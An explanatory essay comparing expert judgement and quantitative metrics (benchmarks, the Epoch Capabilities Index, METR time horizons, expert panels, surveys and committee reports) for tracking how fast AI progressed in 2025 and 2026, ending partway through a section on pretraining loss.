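# Expert judgement and quantitative metrics in tracking and forecasting AI progress

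## What it means to measure or to judge a year of AI progress

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) sum up its progress in two main ways. One is to measure it by running AI models on fixed sets of tasks, recording the scores and drawing a trend through them. The other is for a researcher or a panel to judge the year as a whole, based on the scores, their own use of the products, and what companies and scientists have done with them.

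AI companies have begun to tie commitments to assessments of AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and that automation of that research must be a plausible cause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits, set partly by measuring their models, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor those models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the idea and supports the search for shared measures.

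The question underlying such thresholds is whether AI improved faster this year than last. A reader could get three different answers from a table of benchmark scores, an index, and a well-informed person.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. GPQA, for example, is a set of science questions that experts wrote so that people could not simply look up the answers on the web. If models climbed from 40 to 85 per cent on such a test last year, they can gain at most 15 points this year, so their scores will show a slowdown however good the new models are. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. They usually respond with a harder benchmark, but a new test often has no scores from the year before.

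A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, avoids part of this problem. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, using a statistical method that also estimates how hard each benchmark is. A steeper line on the index means faster progress, even if models reached the top scores on some of the underlying benchmarks along the way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on this index and three other measures with a straight-line trend. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, but not on the one built from a test that allows a model five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

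An informed reader may see all these numbers and still hesitate to judge the year by them. *AI in 2025*, the editorial of a yearly review of AI safety research, picks out the three measures its author distrusts least and finds that on them progress in 2025 was as fast as ever, or faster. It does not defer to them, however, and concludes that AI had become "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful". This conclusion is consistent with the three measures because they don't measure usefulness.

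How much AI progressed in a year can depend on whether "AI" includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but thinks this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

### The present, the pace and the future

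Some of the disagreement comes from treating three tasks as one: describing what AI can do now, estimating how fast that is changing, and forecasting what it will do later. Each task needs more evidence than the one before, which people can easily overlook when they move from one to the next.

Describing what AI can do now takes only one good assessment. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, would expect a model that does well on GPQA to solve other self-contained science problems at graduate level. But a GPQA score doesn't show how much the model would help a working scientist.

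A person needs two readings on the same scale to say that AI improved, and at least three to say that it improved faster this year than last. The second claim also requires an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 30 to 40. The percentage of correct answers on a test generally isn't, because the last few questions may be far harder than the rest. Epoch AI designed its index so that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

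Another approach is to measure progress in human working time, a unit from outside AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on various tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to models, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, that length was around 50 minutes.

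The time horizon also shows that a metric can be good for one of the three tasks and poor for another. METR's paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly a thousandfold in six years. In a later note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. That error is small compared with a thousandfold rise, but it matters much more over one year, when the horizon grows only a little more than threefold at that pace. Comparing one year's growth with the next year's is harder still, although METR points out that the errors partly cancel when two models are compared, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. The long trend can therefore be solid even when it is unclear whether progress was faster this year than last.

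A forecast is a statement about a future event, with a probability or a range attached. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50 per cent time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of that year. Cotra (2026) explains her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her middle guess to 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40.

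Resolution means deciding how a forecast turned out, under rules set in advance. The wording of those rules matters. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought her forecast much too low. But the 95 per cent confidence interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range she had given. Resolving the forecast by "METR's central estimate, as published on 31 December" would settle the question, while honest people could still disagree if the rule were based on the model's real time horizon.

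### Where measuring shades into judging

A metric is a number produced by a stated procedure that others can repeat. Benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons are metrics. An overall judgement is a verdict on a period of AI progress that a person or panel reaches by weighing many kinds of evidence without a fixed formula. Some authors call it a gestalt, as in the full title of *AI in 2025*.

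Expert judgement and quantitative metrics differ only in degree. Cotra's forecast combined the two, starting from a trend line that she adjusted upwards using her own judgement. Metrics also involve a good deal of human choice. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and somebody has to decide which ones qualify. METR made similar choices for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which kept the earlier method but added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. On the new tasks, the trend since 2023 has a doubling time of 131 days, compared with 165 on the old ones. METR thinks the new set is better but says it measures a slightly different quantity. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest.

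Some benchmarks rely on human graders. The Remote Labor Index gives AI models real freelance jobs, and graders compare the models' work with work that the customer accepted. The score is a percentage, but it is based on the graders' opinions of work such as drawings and videos.

Expert judges also rely on metrics. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the team studied performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team reached an overall judgement that progress was running at about twice the earlier pace, but the main public evidence for it is a capability index. Using the index still required judgement. Lorica notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to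 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included.

People who distrust the benchmark charts also use numbers to make their case. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's tasks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It finds that the extrapolations greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

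Measurement and judgement differ in the last step, from the evidence to the answer. Anyone with the same data can recalculate an index and check the result, but a judge can only give reasons, and another judge may accept all of them yet weigh them differently.

### Four tests

Since both methods involve choices, it helps to hold them to the same standards. The most important are validity, repeatability, resistance to gaming, and whether anyone can later show that the answer was wrong.

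A number or a verdict is valid if it captures what people care about. The standard complaint against benchmarks is that they lack validity, and their makers share this complaint. METR concedes at the start of its 2025 paper that the real-world meaning of benchmark results "remains unclear". Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, has said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than followed. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, quotes Cotra's explanation that benchmarks are "clean and contained" while the world is messy. Results also depend on which subject is tested. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. A metric can also leave out a whole stage of training. Pachocki's proposal uses pretraining loss,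 which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. An overall judgement can take all of these things into account, but it is much harder to tell whether it weighs them sensibly.

Metrics are clearly more repeatable than judgements, though not perfectly so. When METR moved its tests to different software and ran three models on the new task set in both systems, the time horizons barely changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 minutes in one and 57 in the other. Epoch AI's index is a little less stable, because Epoch refits all of it as results come in, and an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested the model. Judgements vary more. *AI in 2025* notes that informed people disagree even about what the year achieved. Asking more people doesn't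 automatically help. Anthropic cited a survey on the use of its models as evidence in a risk report, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk. The reviewers' objections included the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions, meaning answers whose stated confidence matches how often they prove right.

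An assessment resists gaming if it stays accurate even when the people being assessed care about the result. Developers can train their models towards particular benchmarks, even unintentionally, which raises the models' scores more than their ability. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' time horizons in 2025, and that the topic of each task was public. A company that trained its models on those topics for ordinary commercial reasons would have raised their measured time horizons. One commenter agreed that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but said that six years of steady growth and similar trends in other data were much harder to explain away.

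A judge has no fixed set of questions that AI companies can train their models on, which is a real protection. But the companies control much of what a judge sees. They decide when to announce scores, usually at the launch of a new model, and could have something much stronger that they haven't announced. Cotra would like them to publish their best internal scores on a regular schedule instead. Even the METR team inside Anthropic worked under such limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the strongest part of the case and decide whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

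Measurements and judgements also differ in how easily they can be shown wrong. Anyone with access to the model and the tasks can check a benchmark score by running the test again. The judgement "more impressive but not proportionally more useful" is harder to test. It may well be true, but it has no unit or date, and it is difficult to name an event that would have refuted it. The same author praises a forecaster for writing down predictions for 2025 beforehand, because they gave a concrete picture of what unusually fast progress would have looked like.

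Judgement can meet this test if people commit to their predictions in advance. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks between 100 and 200 people for detailed predictions about AI six months, one year and five years ahead. The panel includes AI experts, economists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Some of the questions are about benchmark scores. Others are about things no benchmark score would settle, such as whether companies will report that they are hiring more slowly because of AI, or whether an AI system will manage to plan a real event.

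## How an overall judgement of a year is made

An overall judgement of a year of AI progress usually comes from one author, a committee that writes a report, or a panel whose members each rate what AI can do. A review by one author is the easiest to follow from evidence to verdict, because one person weighed it all.

### One author's review

*AI in 2025* is a review of this kind. Its author describes it as "subjective impressions plus one new graph plus 300 links". Much of the part on capabilities is a list of reasons to think that progress in 2025 was above trend and a list of reasons to think it wasn't.

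The sceptical list begins with doubts about what a rising score means. The author thinks apparent progress mixes real general improvement with the effects of test questions leaking into the training data, training aimed at benchmarks, and training on a narrow set of practical tasks. The author guesses, with low confidence, that each of these four accounts for a quarter of the apparent progress. If that is about right, most of the year's apparent gains would not carry over to new kinds of work.

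Other items on the list concern how companies built their models. They kept enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, but the year's biggest models disappointed people, and smaller models with better training after that stage overtook them. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check. After two years of this, the author still couldn't tell how far it helped with tasks that no computer can check. Several companies were at about the same level in late 2025, whereas *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, had described the leading company starting to pull away by then with help from its own AI. The author took this as weak evidence that AI wasn't yet doing much to speed up AI research.

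The case for fast progress rests partly on the three measures that the author distrusts least: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, and ADeLe, which scores models on 18 abilities. On these measures, the yearly rate of improvement in 2025 kept up with the yearly rate over the whole preceding era of language models.

Even this calculation took some judgement. The author ignored one early growth rate on Epoch's index because two runs gave 48 and 85 points, while other runs differed by less than four. The author also took a weighted average of the 18 abilities to get a single ADeLe figure for each model, although a researcher who had helped with the tests pointed out that, strictly speaking, the abilities can't be combined.

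The author doesn't rely on the result, partly because AI companies are under strong pressure to do well on any measure that people watch. (ADeLe may have escaped this so far, but only because few people know about it.) The author gives more weight to ordinary use. The author began using language models for real work in May 2025, mostly for searching, and considers a quick poll in which other people reported a similar change "worth more to me than any benchmark".

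The author gives less credit to formal studies of usefulness. Researchers at the St Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used workers' own reports to estimate that AI raised productivity by 1.2 per cent. The author calls this "not strong", since the data were a year old and the estimate assumes that work done with AI is as good as work done without it. In a METR trial, experienced programmers were less productive with AI, but the author sets that result aside because most of them had little practice with it. The author does accept the trial's finding that even skilled people are very bad at predicting how much AI helps them, which should make one a little wary of the poll too.

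No index takes in evidence as varied as this, and the author can use it to explain the year as well as measure it. The author's explanation is that models improved at what companies had trained them for, such as coding and reading images, and did not improve hugely at much else. Companies may even have been trading some abilities for others. The author checked this against the ADeLe scores and found that OpenAI's o3 was worse than its predecessor on 11 per cent of abilities, while the three earlier models in the comparison had lost none. This uneven progress explains how AI could become much more impressive without becoming proportionally more useful, which was the author's verdict.

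The weighting is the weak point because the author never states how much each item on the two lists counts. The author attached prediction markets to several open questions, which will help with those questions but not with the overall verdict.

One reader, a programmer, thought the review dramatically understated what programmers had experienced. In 2024, the reader said, AI made too many things up to do much, but from February or March 2025 it was "scary useful" and kept getting better. Programmers now described what they wanted, ran the result and repeated this a couple of times. The reader compared the change to the move from assembly language, which is close to what the machine runs, to a modern programming language, a move that originally took about 40 years. The reader also expected the economic data to lag behind the products that programmers were now building.

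Another comment suggested why the two views might differ. A tool becomes useful once its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump to people whose work has just reached that point. Coding may have reached it in 2025, while other skills had not. The author agreed, replied that the review already treated coding as an exception, and promised a footnote. The overall judgement stood, but it averages over very different kinds of work, and a programmer could reasonably have reached a different one.

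Individual authors are now publishing reviews of 2026. One is *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the ninth in an annual series. Benaich begins his summary of the year by saying that AI agents, which carry out work over many steps, are doing valuable work in software and science. He writes that much of the work on the report goes into deciding what deserves attention, checking what the evidence supports and debating it with researchers and people who build AI. He has invested in AI companies since 2013. That probably helps him find things out, but it also gives him a stake in what he concludes, and readers can't tell how much it affects his choices.

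### A committee's report

A committee spreads the weighing of evidence over many people. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments started after a summit in Britain in 2023 and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They adopted the reviewers' comments "where appropriate".

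The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first edition, gives the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the text. The chair must first try to bring the panel of nominated experts to a consensus. If the panel can't agree at its meetings, the chair decides without a vote. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. In the 2026 edition, the panel again had only an advisory role, and the writers, under the chair, had full discretion over the content.

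The resulting text is agreed only in a limited sense. A disclaimer in the 2026 edition says the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any particular contributor. In the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The rules require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but not how many hold each view, so readers may not be able to tell a sentence that nearly everyone supported from one that the chair had to settle.

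Voting could supply that count. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, recommended that an advisory council aim for consensus but be able to approve the final report, or change its language, by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent. It acknowledged that this might differ from the practice of other scientific panels, such as the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Under such a rule, the report could include a sentence that a third of the council opposed and still be issued in the whole panel's name.

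Groups that need consensus tend to favour statements that are hard to object to. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI had continued to improve in 2025, especially in mathematics, coding and working autonomously, but that leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Their list of the year's key developments doesn't compare the speed of progress in 2025 with that in 2024. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That range is so wide that few contributors could have disagreed with it and few later events could show it wrong. For this edition, they also drew on scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and on work by the Forecasting Research Institute to make the possible outcomes more specific.

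The committee soon found a year too long to wait between editions, and in October 2025 it published the first of its shorter Key Updates. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why. When the first full edition came out that January, models that reason step by step before answering were new, and nobody knew what they would lead to. By October, millions of people used them every day without thinking much about it. Bengio and his colleagues worried that as people get used to each new ability, they find it harder to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is changing, which is a problem for anyone who judges a year partly by impressions.

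Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that the panel again gave only technical feedback on the updates.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also put the scores in context. Leading systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 per cent in less than a year. But systems then succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time at tasks such as simulated customer service, and their overall effect on jobs was limited.

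A committee's choice of figure still affects readers' impressions. In October the writers reported that the 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours since January. In February they wrote that AI could "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The two statements are compatible, because a model can handle longer tasks if it is allowed to fail half the time, but they would give a policymaker quite different ideas of what AI could do.

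Two other committees reported later in 2026. One was the panel for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which publishes every five years. As Smith explains in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), the panel answers 12 standing questions and compares its answers with the previous panel's, which gives readers some continuity even when the judges change. The 2026 panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and noted that few people had predicted where AI would be. But Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the panel's view that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in national economic data or in companies' returns. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

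The other was the UN's scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary report in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, as saying that AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report also warn that clear evidence of a risk may arrive too late for governments to act on it. Since Bengio leads both, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected committees would be.

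### A panel that rates AI

Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD tried to get something more exact than prose from its experts by asking computer scientists whether AI could pass tests the OECD had written for people. These included the Survey of Adult Skills, which covers literacy and numeracy, and the science part of PISA, the OECD's international school test. Many AI benchmarks already existed, but most covered narrow tasks, and they didn't always allow a comparison with human skills.

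In a pilot study in 2016, the experts met for two days and answered yes, no or maybe to each of 113 questions. They had to imagine a team with one year and a million dollars to build a system out of current techniques. In the later PISA study, each expert first sketched a design for an AI system and then judged how it would do on each question. Advisers to the project favoured asking "How confident are you that your AI system could carry out this task?", with answers on a scale of probabilities and a "don't know" option. One answer then captures both the expert's view of AI and their confidence in it. The experts also gave their reasons in writing.

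Finding enough experts was difficult. A core group of 10 to 15 people had worked with the project from the start. To see whether a much larger panel was feasible, the OECD contacted 170 experienced computer scientists, 119 of them on the core group's recommendation. Only 44 answered the first email. The project randomly divided them into four groups and offered them €800, co-authorship of a report, both, or nothing. Money was a much better incentive than co-authorship, but only 18 people completed the survey. Another 15 responses came from graduate students, whom the OECD offered €250 each.

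Who drops out of a panel matters as much as how many do. People in industry were often uneasy about taking part because they had to protect business secrets, but some of them would have known the most about the newest systems. Recruiting by recommendation may also produce a panel of people who think alike.

To deal with disagreement, the OECD adapted the Delphi method. In the standard version, experts answer a survey separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, repeating this until they agree. Anonymity makes it harder for a dominant person to sway the rest. The OECD added a three-hour online meeting after the first round, because only one or two experts might know of a system that could do a particular task. It then invited everyone to revise their ratings. Nobody did, although many had explained during the meeting how they would change their answers.

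In 2021, the OECD's experts gave conflicting ratings of AI on the numeracy questions, even though their written reasons and discussion showed broad agreement about what AI could do. Some rated AI's ability to answer those exact questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a wider skill. The experts also knew different fields, so an expert on language might not have followed recent work on computer vision.

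The OECD tried several times to improve its instructions but still couldn't get adequate agreement in the experts' ratings, so it turned to benchmarks, competitions and formal evaluations. The experts had already been citing such results to justify their ratings. The OECD now relies on experts more to find and interpret these results than to guess at AI's performance, although it still sees a use for their ratings where no direct measures exist.

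### Combining opinions

An organiser can get a single answer from a group through behavioural aggregation, in which the members talk until they reach a common view, or mathematical aggregation, in which they answer separately and the organiser calculates the result. Many established methods mix the two.

| Method | What the experts do | How the group gets its answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Answer once, alone | Average, usually with equal weights |
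| Classical method | Answer test questions as well as the real ones, alone | Average that gives more weight to experts who did well on the test questions |
| Delphi | Answer alone, see the group's answers, revise | Average with equal weights |
| IDEA | Answer alone, discuss, answer again alone | Average with weights based on test questions |
| Sheffield method | Discuss, with a facilitator | Consensus |

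As Baret and colleagues explain, discussion lets people share facts and move towards the view of whoever knows most about a question. It can also make a group more extreme or more confident than its members were at the start. Taking a plain average of separate judgements avoids this, but it counts every expert equally, however well informed they are. Weighting experts by their answers to test questions can correct for that if the organiser finds questions that show who knows more, though some experts may resent being tested.

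The choice of average also matters. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example in which one expert puts the chance of an event at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, so the ordinary mean is 5.5 per cent. If the first expert had said 0.1 per cent, the mean would fall only to 5.05 per cent, even though that expert's estimate would be ten times smaller.

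The geometric mean of odds reacts much more to extreme answers. Calculating it for two experts means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. Chances of 1 and 10 per cent are odds of 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product is about 0.0335, and 0.0335 divided by 1.0335 gives 3.2 per cent. With 0.1 and 10 per cent, the result falls to 1.0 per cent. This method is better if the expert with the extreme opinion has good grounds for it, and worse if that expert is merely overconfident. A single answer of zero makes the group's answer zero, unless somebody else has said 100 per cent, in which case the mean is undefined.

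Adamczewski settled on the median, the middle opinion, though he said he had very low confidence that this was an improvement. On some questions no average describes the group well. For the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2080, he found one large cluster of researchers close to zero and another close to 100 per cent.

### How the wording changes the answer

Those opinions came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times since 2016. In 2023, 2,778 AI researchers took part. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two dates ought to be close because occupations consist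 of tasks.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. But a single word may not account for all of it. The version about tasks also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations followed a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have made respondents think harder about what those jobs involve.

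The answers also depended on whether respondents had to give a year or a probability. Half gave the year by which an event would have a certain chance of happening, and half gave the chance that it would happen by a certain year. The median estimate of the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 was 50 per cent. But when respondents were asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50 per cent, about 85 per cent named 2043 or earlier.

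Readers also add bias by choosing which result to repeat. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. He prefers to pool the two questions into one forecast, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103, which is harder to quote selectively. But he concedes that a purist could say researchers have no stable opinion to report.

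A question about the past year is easier to answer than one about the next hundred, and its wording may matter less. But the OECD's experts interpreted their questions in different ways even when judging the AI of the time. The question "Was progress faster this year?" also leaves open, among other things, which models count and what they should have become better at.

### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

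Some critics think it is a mistake to ask AI researchers for such forecasts. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that AI Impacts treated its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. Based on research in sociology, they expect the people closest to a technology to be less sure about it than those one step removed.

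Their own survey asked researchers for opinions instead of predictions, including an open question about what worried them most about AI. The answers fell into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 11 per cent, and only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk. AI Impacts had found that the median researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe in that 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation. They show how much survey findings about AI researchers' views depend on the question asked.

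Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, defends it in the organisation's *FAQ*. Much of her defence concerns who took part. In 2023 her team invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about AI would have no special reason to accept. The team paid respondents and tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else.

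Grace also compares response rates, giving 15 per cent for her survey and 4 per cent for O'Donovan's, which somewhat overstates the gap. Her 15 per cent counts everyone who entered any answer, whereas the 4,260 responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed are about 4 per cent of the people they invited. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which is the fairer comparison because it matches the share of people who started their survey. They offered no payment, and they accept that people interested in the questions were probably more likely to reply.

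Grace's checks are good evidence that her survey reflects what AI researchers believe, but they can't show that those beliefs are accurate, and she doesn't claim that they do. She grants that researchers' predictions change with the framing of the question and vary so widely that individual researchers must on average be fairly inaccurate. She still thinks researchers are worth asking, because nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes or restricts a technology has already guessed at its benefits and harms, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide.

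The critics' objection is strongest for forecasts of distant dates and of effects on society, which AI researchers don't study for a living, and weaker for judgements about what happened last year. The experts in the OECD's pilot study were more confident about the next five years than about the longer term, because they could link the near future to current research. But even on present-day AI, none of them could keep up with everything outside their own specialty.

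## How metrics sum up a year of progress, and where they fail

A capability index combines scores from many specialties under a fixed rule, so people can use the results without being expert in every field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test can't separate models that all score near 0 or all score near 100, so the method combines several benchmarks. When a model has taken both an older test and a newer one, its scores help show how the two tests compare.

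### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The whole index rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark, and the score runs from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α_b (alpha) sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

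Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and two models score 88 and 27 per cent on it. The better model is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, since σ(2) is about 0.88, and the other is one unit below it, since σ(−1) is about 0.27. The models are therefore three units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only one and a half units apart, because scores on a steep benchmark go from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

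The curve also determines how much each percentage point counts. With a slope of 1, the steps from 50 to 73 per cent, from 73 to 88 and from 88 to 95 each count as one unit, so seven points near the top count as much as 23 in the middle. A model can therefore keep rising on the index while its raw scores seem to level off.

Epoch starts with only the benchmark scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce them most closely. Exam designers call this approach item response theory, and chess ratings are calculated in a similar way, with opponents in place of benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch has set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. An earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7. It therefore makes no sense to call a model at 150 "15 per cent better" than one at 130.

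On this scale, Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the two years to the end of 2025 as over the two years before, with the growth rate rising by 90 per cent in April 2024. The growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40 per cent in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models and companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

A change in a four-year trend is much easier to establish than a difference between two particular years. In the scores that Epoch lists, whether progress was faster in 2024 or 2025 depends on the release date of one model. The best model at the end of 2023 was GPT-4, at 125.8. A year later it was OpenAI's o1, at 142.3, and at the end of 2025 it was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0. The top score therefore rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 11.7 in 2025. But o1 is dated 17 December 2024. Had OpenAI released it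 three weeks later, the best model of 2024 would have been o1-mini, at 136.4, and the gains would have been 10.6 and 17.6 points. The scores are also uncertain, especially the older ones. Epoch's interval for the GPT-4 score runs from 114.6 to 132.7.

A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. ADeLe, one of the three measures in *AI in 2025*, gives a profile of 18 abilities. It rates how much each test question demands of each ability, and a model's level on an ability is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. A profile can show that a new model has got worse at something, as o3 did, whereas an index shows only the net change. However, a profile doesn't give a single rate of progress.

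### Time horizons

METR estimates a time horizon with the same S-shaped curve. It replaces the estimated difficulty of a benchmark with something people can measure, the time that a skilled person needs for a task:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this equation t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β (beta) is a slope. METR runs the model on its tasks and finds the values of h and β that best fit the successes and failures. With a slope of 1 and natural logarithms, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

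The equation assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, estimating the shape of the relationship from the data. The assumption held up fairly well for most task lengths, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

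The leading models had passed the 30-minute mark by early 2025, so part of the growth before then came easily. A tenfold gain since then has required a larger improvement than an earlier tenfold gain, but the two look equal on a chart with evenly spaced doublings.

*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while its long ones tend to need specialist skills, such as programming machine-learning systems. When the horizon rises, the estimate therefore can't show whether models have become better at staying on course for hours or have learned more machine learning.

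Users' experience can change even when the model doesn't, because a model needs software around it to run commands, read files and keep track of its work. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement programmers felt between April and December 2025 came from such software, especially Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and criticises METR for not testing these products. If that is right, time horizons measured with METR's own software don't reflect some of what changed that year.

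### Pretraining loss

An older measure, pretraining loss, needs no test questions. During pretraining, a model reads text in short pieces called tokens, usually a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text, and a lower value is better.

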